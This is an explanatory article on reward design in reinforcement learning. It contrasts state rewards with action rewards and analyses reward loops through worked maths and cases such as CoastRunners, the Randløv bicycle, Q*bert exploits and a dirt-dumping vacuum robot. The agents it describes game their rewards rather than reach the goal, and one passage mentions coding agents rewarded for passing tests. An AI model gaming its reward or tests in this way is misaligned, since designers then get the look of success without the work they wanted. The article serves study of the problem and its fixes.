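# Rewarding States Instead of Actions, and How Agents Collect Reward Without Reaching the Goal

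## States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number, and the designer decides what earns it. A poor choice can let the agent collect reward without achieving the designer's goal. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even at the cost of losing the game.

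### A delivery robot as a decision process

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. *1.6 Prototypical Applications*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an office robot that carries packages, mail and coffee. In a simplified example, the robot's world has three places in a row (a mail room, a corridor and an office), and its task is to bring one parcel from the mail room to the office.

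A *state* is the designer's description of the agent's environment at one moment. Here it records where the robot is and whether the parcel is in the mail room, in the corridor or aboard the robot. The robot can be in three places, so there are nine such states. In a tenth state, the parcel is in the office and the run ends. The description leaves out the people in the corridor, so nothing the robot learns can depend on them.

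In each state the robot takes one of four *actions*: left, right, pick up or put down. The *transitions* give the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Suppose a move works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

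A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. With four actions and nine states, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 different fixed policies, nearly all of them useless. *12.5 Decision Processes*, from the same textbook as the delivery robot, calculates that a robot on a ten-by-ten grid has about 10⁶⁰ policies, too many to try one at a time.

What ranks one policy above another is the *return*, the total reward collected over time, with later rewards usually counted for less:

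G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Small differences in γ have a large effect over many steps. Suppose the robot works in a much larger building and is 50 steps away from earning its 100 points for a delivery. Those points are worth 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a point, at γ = 0.9 and about 60 points at γ = 0.99.

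| Discount factor | 100 points after 10 steps | 100 points after 50 steps | 1 point at every step, forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 90.4 | 60.5 | 100 |

So at γ = 0.9, taking a single point now is worth more to the robot than setting out on the delivery. The last column uses the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). It shows how much a small reward can be worth when the robot collects it forever, which makes reward loops attractive.

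Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons to discount future rewards. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the return finite when the task never ends, and it favours policies that reach the goal sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at the next step, so γ = 0.9 suits an agent that expects to last about 10 steps and γ = 0.99 suits one that expects to last about 100.

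The second reason is easy to underrate. In an exercise in Sutton and Barto's book, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it doesn't improve however long it trains. A five-square example in Murphy's survey shows why. At γ = 1, every square from which the agent will eventually reach the goal has the same value, so a step in the wrong direction doesn't lower the return. At γ = 0, only the square next to the goal has any value. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value. Sutton and Barto note that designers of maze tasks often get the same effect by giving a reward of −1 for every step before the escape.

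### What a reward function can depend on

A designer can let the reward depend on more or less of what happens in a step. *Reinforcement Learning for Learning of Dynamical Systems in Uncertain Environment* (2019), a tutorial, sets out the three usual forms:

- **R(s)** depends on the state alone. It can pay 100 points when the parcel is in the office. If a colleague carried the parcel there, the robot would get the same 100.
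- **R(s, a)** depends on the state and the action taken in it. It can pay a point for choosing "right" with the parcel aboard, and it pays that point even when the wheels slip.
- **R(s, a, s′)** depends on the state before, the action and the state after. It can pay for a move that succeeded and charge for one that slipped.

The third form is sometimes necessary because the reward can depend on the starting state, the action and the final state together. Another robot in Sutton and Barto's book collects empty cans and has two battery levels, high and low. If it searches on a low battery, it may find cans and stay on low, or the battery may die and somebody has to rescue and recharge it, for a reward of −3. The battery is high after a rescue, but it is also high after the robot drives home to recharge, for a reward of 0, so the final state isn't enough to distinguish the two. The starting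 state and the action aren't enough either, because searching on a low battery can end with or without a rescue.

For many purposes a designer can still simplify. Averaging over the possible next states turns the third form into the second:

R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′), summed over s′.

If a slip carries a 10-point penalty and happens one time in ten, the average penalty for the move is 1 point. Replacing the actual penalty with this average doesn't change any policy's expected return, so the best policy stays the same. But it loses the spread between lucky and unlucky runs, which matters to anyone who cares about bad cases as well as the mean. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (2016) gives a conversion that preserves this spread by treating each transition, the pair of "state before" and "state after", as a single state of a larger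 process. A reward on states alone then reproduces the full distribution of total reward.

The conversion means that the line between rewarding states and rewarding behaviour depends on how the designer defines the state. If the state includes a record of the robot's last action, R(s) can reward actions as easily as R(s, a) can. It is therefore more useful to classify rewards by what they depend on than by their notation. A *state reward* depends on the condition of the environment, whatever the agent did to bring it about, while an *action reward* depends on what the agent does, whatever the result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses terms from ethics for much the same contrast. Consequentialist objectives evaluate outcomes, and deontological ones evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when a system trains to imitate people. An old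 piece of advice to designers is to prefer state rewards.

### Sparse and dense reward

The delivery robot gets its 100 points only when it puts the parcel down in the office. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines the *reward density* of a task as the share of its transitions that give more than the base reward, which is the reward for an ordinary step. The three-room robot has 48 possible transitions, counting slips, and one of them gives more than the base reward, so the density is about 0.02. Reward is *sparse* when the density is above zero but far below 1, and *dense* otherwise, though the definition sets no exact threshold.

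Sparse reward is hard to learn from because the agent first has to reach the goal by accident. Starting in the office, the robot needs six actions: left, left, pick up, right, right, put down. If it chooses actions at random, the chance of this sequence is 1 in 4,096, and slips lower it further. Longer routes also work, so in three rooms the robot will soon make a delivery by chance, but in a real building it may not. Until the first delivery, every run returns 0, so the robot can't tell from the returns which runs came closer to succeeding.

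Even after the first success, learning takes a while to spread. Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state onward. Temporal-difference learning, which Murphy presents among the basic methods, corrects that estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and its estimate, and the learning rate η sets how much of that difference to correct. If η = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and all estimates start at 0, the first delivery raises the estimate for "in the office, parcel aboard" from 0 to 10. On the next successful run, the estimate for the state before it, "in the corridor, parcel aboard", rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9. The run after that begins to raise the estimate for the mail-room state. With this simple rule, the effect of the reward moves back by about one state per run.

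Designers therefore add *shaping reward*, extra reward on top of the task's own, to speed up learning. The robot might get 10 points for picking up the parcel, or a little for every step closer to the office. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls a distance-based reward a reasonable solution when the only other signal is whether the agent has reached its goal. It also warns that the added reward can bias the agent towards worse strategies. The parcel robot could collect its 10 points again and again by lifting and dropping the same parcel.

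Dense reward helps more on some tasks than on others. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares dense and sparse rewards on a task where the agent has to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Both rewards gave 100 points for reaching the target. The dense reward also scored the direction and size of each turn, while the sparse reward subtracted one point per step. (This still counts as sparse because the penalty is the same whatever the agent does.) Over five training runs with each reward, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same final level.

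Reddy and colleagues, whose work Sutton and Barto recount, set out to train a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight according to the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, but at realistic flight lengths it failed to learn. A reward at every step that combined the speed and acceleration of the vertical wind worked best, and with it the glider learned to spiral upwards inside a column of rising air. The height gained also increased with the discount factor γ, up to a peak at 0.99.

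However, reward density is a poor guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts took a small environment with 101 transitions, 3 of which gave a reward, and removed up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density, but an agent exploring at random reached the exit less often. In another experiment, agents had to cross laser beams on the way to an exit and at first received no reward for crossing. Adding a shaping reward at the moment of crossing sped up learning considerably. Delaying that reward by one to four steps didn't change the density, but the policies got worse as the delay increased. A few rewards placed right after the steps that matter seem to help more than many rewards placed elsewhere.

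### Intended and assigned reward

A Markov decision process takes its reward function as given. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that the model contains no information about where that function comes from. In practice, a person writes it or fits it to data, and there are then two functions to distinguish. The *intended reward* scores outcomes by what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written that function down. The *assigned reward* is the function the agent trains on.

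In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function covers only those. Her intended reward penalises lava heavily, but she didn't think to specify this, and the assigned reward gives lava an arbitrary value. When the robot encounters lava, it may drive straight in. Tests on lawns and paths would not have revealed the problem, because the two reward functions produce the same behaviour where there is no lava.

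Other authors distinguish the "true" reward from the "proxy" reward. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity rewarded in place of what is wanted. For example, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could be rewarded for the number of automatic tests its program passes. Fitting the reward function to data does not remove the problem. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), learned reward functions, like hand-written ones, are often only proxies for what the designer intends.

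Training responds only to the assigned reward. In the update rule above, the designer's wishes can enter only through the number r, which comes from the assigned function. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose, reduces this dependence by having the agent treat the written function as evidence about the intended one. But the agent still has no other evidence besides the setting Alice wrote the function for.

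The intended reward does influence the agent, but more slowly, through the designer's revisions. Sutton and Barto describe reward design in practice as informal trial and error, in which the designer watches what the agent does, judges it by the criteria the reward was supposed to capture, changes the reward and trains again. This fixes only the mismatches that somebody notices, and Alice would not have noticed hers.

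The assigned reward can differ from the intended one for good reason. The glider was rewarded for finding fast-rising air, although the goal was height, because rewarding height taught it nothing. Sutton and Barto cite other experiments in which an agent with limited time, information or computing power came closer to the designer's goal by learning from a different reward. An assigned reward should be judged by how well the policy it produces would score on the intended reward.

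## Rewarding the state of the world instead of the agent's behaviour

### Two textbook rules

The advice to prefer state rewards appears in two widely used textbooks. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) discuss a robot that vacuums a dirty floor. They offer the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift as a plausible measure of success, but warn in a footnote that a clever agent could score well by bringing dirt indoors every morning and promptly removing it. They add that the owner really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder than weighing the dirt.

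By the third edition, in 2010, the warning had moved into the main text of *Intelligent Agents*, and the robot no longer had to fetch dirt from outside, because it could clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it up again. The chapter suggests giving one point for each clean square at each time step instead, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Its general rule is to base the measure on "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave.

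The rule refers to the environment because an agent scored on its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself. The rule has exceptions. The same chapter lists "legal" among the qualities of a good automated taxi trip, and legality depends on how the taxi drives as well as where it ends up.

Sutton and Barto describe reward as the designer's way of telling a robot what to achieve, "not how you want it achieved". A chess program should therefore earn reward only for winning, not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A designer who knows something about good play can put that knowledge into the agent's starting policy or its first estimates of V(s). Training can correct mistakes in either of these, but not in the reward.

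The reward should depend on a state of the world, and that state should be one the designer wants for its own sake. These two rules overlap, but a reward can follow the first and break the second. In chess, control of the centre is a condition of the board, so a reward for it would be a state reward, but Sutton and Barto would still reject it because controlling the centre is only a means to winning.

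### The vacuum cleaner over 1,000 steps

The textbook's robot vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares, A and B. Suppose both are dirty and the robot starts on A. It can move left or right, suck up dirt or do nothing. The dumping trick needs an action the textbook's world doesn't have, "dump", which empties the robot's bag onto the square where it stands. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and the designer scores each step by what the floor looks like after it.

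An honest cleaner sucks, moves right, sucks again and then does nothing. A looping robot stays on A and alternates between sucking and dumping. If the reward is one point each time a robot sucks up dirt, the honest cleaner earns 2 points and the looping robot earns 500.

With one point per clean square per step, the order reverses. The honest cleaner has one clean square after each of the first two steps and two clean squares after each of the other 998. The looping robot has one clean square half the time and none the other half:

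Honest cleaner: 1 + 1 + (2 × 998) = 1,998

Looping robot: (1 × 500) + (0 × 500) = 500

No policy can score higher than the winner under either reward. Under the reward on sucking, the square beneath the robot is clean after it sucks up dirt, so it can't earn another point on the next step, and 500 is the most it can get. Under the floor reward, no robot can have both squares clean before the third step, so 1,998 is the maximum. The looping robot therefore follows one of the best possible policies for the reward on sucking, so the loop isn't a training failure, and better training would make it more likely.

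Even with discounting, the reward for sucking favours the looping robot. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, it is worth about 50 points to the looping robot and 2 to the robot that simply cleans. The floor reward is worth about 50 points to the looping robot and 198 to the robot that simply cleans.

Whether an agent can exploit an action reward depends on what else it can do. Without the dump action, neither robot could earn more than 2 points for sucking, and the honest cleaner would already earn that maximum. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot similarly earns a point for each can, but the reward is harmless because the robot can only search, wait or recharge. If it could also tip out its bin, it could collect the same cans again. A reward that has worked well can therefore fail when an engineer gives the robot a new ability, such as emptying its own bag so that it can work longer.

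People find this loop too. In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem* (2020), tells a story about his friend and co-author Tom Griffiths. Griffiths's young daughter swept some mess off the floor with a toy brush and pan and put it in the trash, and he praised her sweeping. She then dumped the trash back onto the floor to sweep it up and be praised again. Christian says Griffiths rewarded her actions when he should have praised the clean floor.

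### Why the rule helps

The reward for sucking fails because it counts each time the robot cleans a square and ignores each time it makes the square dirty again. Over 1,000 steps, the looping robot cleans its square 500 times and dirties it 500 times, leaving the floor as dirty as it found it. Dumping dirt and carrying it in from the garden both reduce the number of clean squares, so a reward based on the state of the floor needs no separate penalty for either, and the designer doesn't have to think of these tricks in advance.

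Chess has a different problem, because a program can't capture the same piece twice. Suppose it earns points for captures by the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) and nothing for the result. The opponent starts with 39 points of material, and the program scores better by losing after taking 30 of them than by winning after taking 10. Even when it can give checkmate at once, it has a reason to wait, because it can't capture any more pieces once the game ends.

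Designers are tempted to reward captures because captures usually help to win. Arthur Samuel's checkers programs, begun in the 1950s, had no explicit reward for winning and instead tried to gain an advantage in pieces. Sutton and Barto report that this advantage is closely correlated with winning in checkers, and that one version approached better-than-average play. However, it sometimes got worse during long periods of play against itself, and Samuel had to set its largest weight to zero to get it improving again. He thought it had become stuck at a local optimum, a point from which every small change looks worse. Sutton and Barto suggest that its evaluations may instead have become consistent with one another but had little to do with winning.

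Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, received reward only for winning. Its first games sometimes went on for hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won, almost by accident. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as the best earlier programs, which had used extensive backgammon knowledge. Tesauro then added expert knowledge to the program's description of the board but kept the same learning method, and the new version was clearly stronger than all earlier programs. TD-Gammon shows that a program can become very good without any reward for subgoals, at least in a game that somebody always wins. The comparison with Samuel's work is imperfect, because the games differ and Tesauro had decades of progress to draw on.

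A designer can also be wrong about which method is best. TD-Gammon learned to play certain opening positions differently from the best human players, who now follow its example. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with Move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal (DeepMind, 2020). A reward for playing as experts recommend would probably have discouraged both discoveries. DeepMind credits Move 37 to a correct specification of the task, but warns that the same ingenuity can produce undesirable behaviour when the specification is wrong. DeepMind knows of no objective way to tell desirable ingenious solutions from undesirable ones.

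A robot vacuum cleaner might do better to keep dirt out than to suck it up. If it closed the garden door, less dirt would come in, so it would earn more from a reward for a clean floor but less from a reward for sucking up dirt.

An agent rewarded for its actions can also keep collecting reward for a method that has stopped working. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. They use the example to illustrate behaviour that rests on a built-in assumption, but rewards can contain such assumptions too. If the beetle were rewarded for the plugging motions, it would get the full reward even though the nest was still open.

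State rewards are often harder to compute, however. The textbook's robot senses dirt only on its own square. That is enough to count the times it sucks up dirt, but a reward for clean floors also requires knowing the condition of the other square at every step. A simulator already has this information, while in a real house someone would have to install sensors or inspect the floor. Organisations have the same difficulty. Wiblin remarks in the interview with Christian that they may end up rewarding people for going through the motions, and that rewarding the outcome is hard when nobody can measure it well.

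Nor does a state reward guarantee that the agent will learn, as the glider's failure with a reward for height shows.

### Being in a state, entering it or ending in it

"Reward the state" can mean three things. The designer can give reward for every step the world is in the desired state, for each time the world enters it, or only for the state at the end of the run. The table shows the scores of four robots in the two-square world under each reading.

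| Robot | One point per clean square, every step | One point each time a square becomes clean | One point per clean square at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares, then stops | 1,998 | 2 | 2 |
| Sucks and dumps on one square throughout | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Cleans both squares, then dumps and sucks on one, ending with both clean | 1,500 | 500 | 2 |
| Does nothing for 997 steps, then cleans both squares | 4 | 2 | 2 |

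Giving the robot a point each time a square becomes clean brings back the original problem. Only sucking cleans a square in this world, so the robot gets the same points as it would for sucking up dirt. The loop remains even though the reward no longer depends on the robot's action and would be the same if a person cleaned the square.

Christian's remedy for the sweeping problem has the same weakness. If Griffiths praises the clean floor each time it becomes clean, his daughter can still tip out the trash and sweep it up again for more praise. To remove the incentive, he would have to give more praise the longer the floor stayed clean, which would be hard for a parent to do.

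A reward for the end state gives an agent nothing extra for looping, but doesn't discourage it. The robot in the third row spends nearly the whole run making and removing a mess, and gets the same 2 points as the robot that just cleans. The robot that leaves the floor dirty for 997 steps also gets 2 points. Rewarding only the end state is a poor way to reward cleaning, because people use the floor in the meantime. It suits chess, where the position halfway through matters only for its effect on the result.

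The delivery robot from the previous section avoids most of these differences because its run ends when the parcel reaches the office. It can enter that state only once, so rewarding entry is equivalent to rewarding the end state. Discounting makes an early delivery worth more than a late one.

Rewarding the agent at every step suits conditions that should last, such as a clean floor. In other tasks, the agent may linger to collect more reward instead of finishing. The designer must also choose how to combine the rewards from each step. *Intelligent Agents* compares an agent that does a mediocre job all the time with one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. In the two-square world, keeping one square clean throughout the run scores 1,000 points. Keeping both clean for half the run and neither for the other half scores the same, though an owner expecting guests might care a great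 deal about the difference.

Sometimes a designer can get the same behaviour by penalising entry into a bad state. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, the agent moves a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The reward can be +1 for every step before the pole falls, or −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, with discounting so that later falls count for less. Under both rewards, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible. Under the second, it can't gain reward by dropping the pole and starting again, because each fall gives −1 and recovering gives 0.

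## Rewards an agent can collect over and over

The robot that sucks up and dumps the same dirt is exploiting a *reward loop*, a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. The agent collects this gain every time it repeats the loop, so the total depends mainly on how long it can keep going. By comparison, it can usually collect the reward for reaching a goal only once. Each loop needs an event that earns reward and some way to make that event possible again. The designer chooses the event, but the way to repeat it often comes from the environment, where it is easier to miss.

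### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance a simulated bicycle and to ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Randløv describes the balancing task in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent receives the angle of the handlebars and how fast it is changing, along with the bicycle's tilt and the tilt's speed and acceleration. It chooses one of nine actions, each combining a torque on the handlebars with a sideways shift of weight. The reward is −1 for a fall and 0 for every other step. To solve the task, the agent has to stay up for 1,000 seconds, during which it rides about 2.8 km.

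The bicycle learned by Sarsa(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the return for each pair of state and action, Q(s, a), instead of for each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. Each correction is also applied to earlier steps, multiplied by γλ for each step back, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. With Randløv's settings for balancing, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a step taken ten steps earlier gets 54% of the correction. The effect of a reward therefore spreads much faster than one state per run, whether the reward comes from a goal or from a loop.

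Balancing the bicycle has no loop to exploit, because nothing in that task earns a positive reward. The problem arose with steering to a destination. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes the researchers' account of their first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for getting closer to its destination but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

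Suppose the bicycle earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres, it gets 100 metres closer and then 100 metres farther away. If it loses no points for moving away, each lap earns 100 points, and ten laps earn as much as riding all the way to the goal. At the speed of the balancing task, ten laps take about 19 minutes. After that, circling earns more than riding to the goal, unless reaching the goal brings a large reward.

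Under this simplified reward, a circle of any size earns the same amount per metre ridden, so the reward doesn't explain why the bicycle settled on 20 to 50 metres. The cause is probably physical, since Randløv and Alstrøm noted that circles of a certain radius are very stable for a bicycle. A stable circle also avoids the penalty for falling.

Randløv and Alstrøm traced the circling to the lack of a penalty for moving away from the goal, which suggests adding one. If the bicycle also loses a point for every metre it retreats, a full lap earns a total of exactly zero. They went on to solve the combined task of balancing and reaching the goal. The cover design of Sutton and Barto's textbook is based on the paths of Randløv's simulated bicycle.

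*CycleRL* (2026) trains a bicycle controller with rewards for heading instead of progress. The controller gets a constant reward for every step the bicycle stays up, plus rewards that shrink as the bicycle's speed and heading move away from their targets. A circling bicycle points the wrong way for much of each lap, so it earns less than one that holds its course. The constant reward could discourage a controller from reaching a destination if arriving ended the run, but this controller only has to follow a commanded speed and direction.

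### Soccer and video games

One of the smallest recorded loops comes from a soccer-playing robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. It could break and renew contact with a tiny movement, so it could collect the reward repeatedly without moving the ball anywhere.

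Designers of later soccer robots still reward progress towards scoring, but they can make those rewards small. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives scoring a weight of 1,000 and velocity towards the ball a weight of 0.05. A robot approaching the ball at one metre per second would need 20,000 timesteps to earn as much from the approach as from one goal. Running back and forth near the ball might still earn a little reward, but far less than scoring.

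OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race.

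The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It turned in a large circle, timed so that it hit the targets just as they came back. Along the way it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way. DeepMind describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

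In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train agents to play it. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, played a game with each and combined the 50 best into the next network. This method uses only the total score of each game.

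One of the resulting agents gathered some points and then stopped working towards completing the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life in the fall, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could repeat the jump and be rewarded again. The agents could learn this strategy because Chrabaszcz and colleagues had chosen not to end a run at the first lost life. They wanted agents to be able to learn strategies spanning several lives.

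Another agent completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game didn't advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and a bug let the agent quickly gain close to a million points within the limit of 25,000 steps. The trick depended on how the game began, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. Its average over those 30 games was still about 263,000, compared with about 17,000 and 5,000 for the other two networks trained in the same way.

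In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that flees a coyote along a desert road. According to *OCAtari* (2023), the bird scores by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote, and loses one of its three lives if, for example, the coyote catches it or a truck hits it. Several groups of researchers have seen agents get the bird killed near the end of the first level to play that level again. Dying sends the bird back, so the agent can score again from the same ordinary events. Each replay uses up a life, whereas the Q*bert agent could keep repeating its loop because the points it earned replaced the life it lost.

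OpenAI suggested that learning from human demonstrations might prevent such behaviour, because nearly all people would try to finish the boat race. Results from the game Road Runner give some reason to doubt this. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents typically get superhuman scores on the game through an exploit unlike human play. The paper's agent first learned from a human player, whose best score was 20,200, and then trained on the game's score as well. It scored higher than an agent without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps, and matched it after that. Equal scores don't prove that both agents used the exploit, but the demonstrations evidently didn't limit the agent to human scores. An agent that only imitated people might have behaved differently, though in these experiments pure imitation did worse than the human player in every game.

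### Four states and a goal

Klassen illustrates the bicycle's problem with four states in a row before a goal. Each step among the four gives a reward of -1, and the step from the fourth state into the goal gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right among the four states. The reward is then 2 for a step right and still -1 for a step left. An agent that steps right and back again gains 1 point and can repeat the two steps.

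Klassen doesn't discount later rewards, so with unlimited time the loop always wins. With discounting, the answer depends on γ. Let V be the value of stepping right and left forever, starting from the first state. One lap is worth 2 − γ, because the cost of the step back comes one step later. After two steps the agent faces exactly the same future as before, so:

V = (2 − γ) + γ²V

V = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

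Going straight to the goal takes three steps worth 2 each and then the step worth 100:

F = 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

| Discount factor | Stepping back and forth forever | Going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.8 | 103.0 |
| 0.995 | 100.8 | 104.5 |
| 0.999 | 500.8 | 105.7 |

The two values are equal at γ ≈ 0.9952. The figure is near 0.995 because the loop earns half a point per step on average, and γ = 0.995 corresponds to an expected lifetime of about 200 steps. Over 200 steps, the loop earns about 100 points, the same as the goal.

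The agent can do slightly better by collecting all three bonuses first and turning back at the fourth state, one step short of the goal. From there the loop is worth (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 100 once γ is above 0.9950. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore reaches the goal, while one with γ = 0.999 turns back. Discount factors close to 1 are useful for distant goals, as in the glider example, but they also increase the value of loops. The evolution strategy that played Q*bert used no discount factor, so points late in the game counted as much as points at the start.

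Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested a larger version of the problem, as a simplified model of the bicycle, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent started in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid and received a reward for reaching the opposite corner. It also got one point for every move right or down, and nothing for moving left or up. The researchers trained the agent from scratch 50 times, for 100 practice runs each time. With practice, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as it discovered what they call a positive reward cycle.

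With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent next to the goal can earn about 50 points by stepping away and back forever. The reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 49 points to compete with that. The bonus also depends only on the action, so if the edge of the grid stops the agent, it can earn a point at every step by pushing against the edge, for a discounted total of 100 points.

### When a loop pays

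The same calculation works for any loop. Suppose it takes n steps and pays r₁, r₂, … rₙ. One lap is worth

C = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

and repeating it forever is worth C/(1 − γⁿ). The loop is profitable if C is positive. It keeps the agent from the goal if C/(1 − γⁿ) is also greater than the best return the agent could get by finishing from the same state.

As γ approaches 1, the value of a loop with a positive total reward grows without limit, while the value of finishing does not. A larger reward for the goal therefore only raises the γ above which the agent prefers the loop. If the goal in the four-state example gave a reward of 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would turn back once γ passed 0.9995. When actions sometimes fail, as the delivery robot's moves do, a single lap may lose reward even though the loop gains reward on average. The test is then whether any policy that avoids the goal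 has a positive average reward per step.

A positive loop is not always harmful. A robot that earns two points for every step it stands on a clean floor is in one, but a clean floor is what its owner wants. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart and added a reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The agent did much less badly than on the grid, because collecting this reward repeatedly also kept the pole up. However, a perfectly upright pole earns no bonus, so an agent can score higher by letting the pole wobble.

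### Common patches

The simplest fix is to shrink the bonus. In the four-state example, the agent loses 2 points in step penalties on each lap, so without discounting, a lap earns no net reward if the bonus is 2 or less. This works only because steps are penalized. On the grid, ordinary moves had no penalty, so any bonus for moving right or down would have let the agent gain reward by going in a loop.

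A time limit doesn't reliably stop an agent from collecting the same rewards repeatedly. Suppose the four-state run ends after 1,000 steps, with no discounting. If the agent knows how much time is left, its best policy is to step back and forth until four steps remain and then go to the goal. This earns 604 points, against 106 for going there at once, so the agent reaches the goal but wastes nearly the whole run. If the agent can't tell how much time is left, it must follow the same rule throughout, and turning back at the fourth state earns more than going to the goal once the limit exceeds about 200 steps.

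The 10,000-step limit on the grid, where the shortest route takes 38 steps, didn't stop the agent from getting worse. A much tighter limit would make the loop less valuable, but an untrained agent needs enough time to find the goal by chance.

Another option is to give each bonus only once. The four-state agent could then collect at most 9 bonus points, all on the way to the goal, and would lose 2 points on every extra lap. The state has to record which bonuses the agent has already collected. Otherwise the same step from the same state gives a reward of 2 on one occasion and −1 on another, and the agent can't tell which to expect. *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a simpler form of this idea. Its four-legged robot can make only one save per run, so it can't earn more by letting the ball go and stopping it again.

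One-time bonuses fail when the environment keeps producing new things to reward. Rewarding each enemy kill only once wouldn't have stopped the Q*bert agent, because it killed a new enemy on each lap. In the game Alien, another of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear, to collect points for each new arrival.

Rewards for novelty have the same weakness. Some designers reward an agent for reaching places where it is bad at predicting what will happen next, expecting the reward to fade as the agent learns. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burda and colleagues put a screen showing random images in a simulated maze. The agent stayed to watch the screen because the images never became predictable, so it kept receiving the reward.

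Penalizing retreat addresses the cause more directly. In the four-state example, a penalty of 0.5 for each step left still gives the agent a net gain of half a point per lap, and a penalty of 1 removes that gain. For the bicycle, the penalty per metre has to be as large as the reward per metre. If it were half as large, the agent would still gain 50 points from each lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres.

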